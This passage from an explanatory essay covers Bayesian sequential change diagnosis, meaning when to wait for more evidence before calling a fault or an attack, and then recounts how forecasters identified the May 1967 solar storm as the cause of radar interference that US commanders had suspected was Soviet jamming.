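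Evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. If the clue appeared in 60% of attacks and 40% of faults, a review would have the lowest expected loss whether or not the operator saw the clue, so the operator might as well ask for a review immediately.

Dayanik, Goulding and Poor (2007), in *Bayesian sequential change diagnosis*, worked out the best rule for a more general problem, in which new readings keep arriving. A process changes at an unknown time $\theta$ for an unknown reason $\mu$. At time $\tau$ the observer announces that it has changed and names a reason $d$. The expected cost is

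$$R = c\,E\big[(\tau-\theta)^+\big] + E\big[a_{0d}\,\mathbf{1}_{\{\tau<\theta\}} + a_{\mu d}\,\mathbf{1}_{\{\theta\le\tau<\infty\}}\big]$$

The first term adds a penalty of $c$ for every period of delay after the change. In the second, $a_{0d}$ is the penalty for announcing a change that has not happened, and $a_{\mu d}$ is the penalty for naming $d$ when the true reason is $\mu$. A correct answer has no penalty. Announcing earlier reduces the delay but leaves fewer readings to identify the reason from.

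The best rule depends only on the current probabilities. When the cause could be a fault or an attack, the observer updates the probabilities that nothing has changed yet, that a fault has occurred, and that an attack has occurred after each reading. The observer declares a fault for some combinations of these probabilities, declares an attack for others, and waits for another reading for the rest. Dayanik and colleagues prove that this rule reaches a verdict after a finite number of readings on average.

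*Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) proves for a related class of models that a higher penalty for delay leads to an earlier alarm, and that a higher penalty for making observations leads to an earlier verdict.

The rule of Dayanik and colleagues assumes that readings after the change follow one of several known distributions. An attacker may produce readings that follow none of them, and may also adapt to the waiting policy, as in the inspection game. For example, an attacker who knows that the operators always wait six hours can finish in five. Operators can reduce this risk by taking precautions that are easy to undo while they wait, such as switching to a backup instrument or running the plant more slowly.

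### The solar storm of May 1967

Military commanders faced a much more dangerous version of this decision on 23 May 1967, when interference disrupted the radars in Alaska, Greenland and Yorkshire that were supposed to warn the United States of a Soviet missile attack. The commanders suspected Soviet jamming, which they regarded as a potential act of war, but the interference came from the sun. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues reconstruct the event in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (2016), using scientific records and the recollections of Air Force officers.

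A group of sunspots produced three flares that afternoon, US time, along with intense bursts of radio waves. The strongest burst at 606 megahertz was the largest anyone had recorded up to then. Nobody was measuring the sun at the radars' frequency of 440 megahertz, but Knipp and colleagues consider it virtually certain that the emission was extremely strong there too.

There was little time to find the cause. The radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, and according to Earth Magazine's *Space weather forecasters avert war*, bomber crews would have had less time than that to take off. The American Geophysical Union's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016) reports that commanders put additional forces on "ready to launch" status. Calling bombers back after a launch might have been impossible, because the storm was also disrupting radio and the crews had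 orders to complete their mission unless they received a clear recall.

Evidence from outside the radars settled the question. Observatories in New Mexico and Massachusetts had seen the flare and measured the radio burst as they happened. When the command post asked about solar activity, the forecaster on duty, Arnold Snyder, answered that "half the sun has blown away" and then gave a calmer account. The command also learned that all three radar sites were in sunlight, so the sun's radio waves could reach them. The interference later faded along with the solar emission.

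This evidence became available at different times. The forecasters could report the flare and the sun's position immediately. The fading was good confirmation, since a Soviet jammer would have had no reason to follow the sun's output. But the main burst lasted about an hour at one frequency, so the fading may have come too late for a decision within 15 minutes. Knipp and colleagues do not say how long the forecasters took to convince the commanders.

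The forecasters could answer quickly because the Air Force had already set up the observations. It had opened its solar forecasting centre less than two years earlier and had since moved it into the same mountain complex as the air defence command. By May 1967, the centre was issuing four forecasts a day.

The cause of the interference is more certain than how close the United States came to launching its bombers. The solar measurements are well documented, but an official account mentions only a "near incident" and gives no details. Several of the officers who recalled the event also co-wrote the 2016 article. According to Earth Magazine, no detailed accounts exist of what each air base did. Knipp and colleagues believe the bombers were ready to take off but did not.

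Radar operators had made the same mistake during the Second World War, when they attributed interference from the sun to enemy jamming. In July 2002, after another large flare, a radar site reported that it had "painted multiple inbounds". This time the sun had caused an actual false positive, in which the radar showed incoming targets that did not exist.
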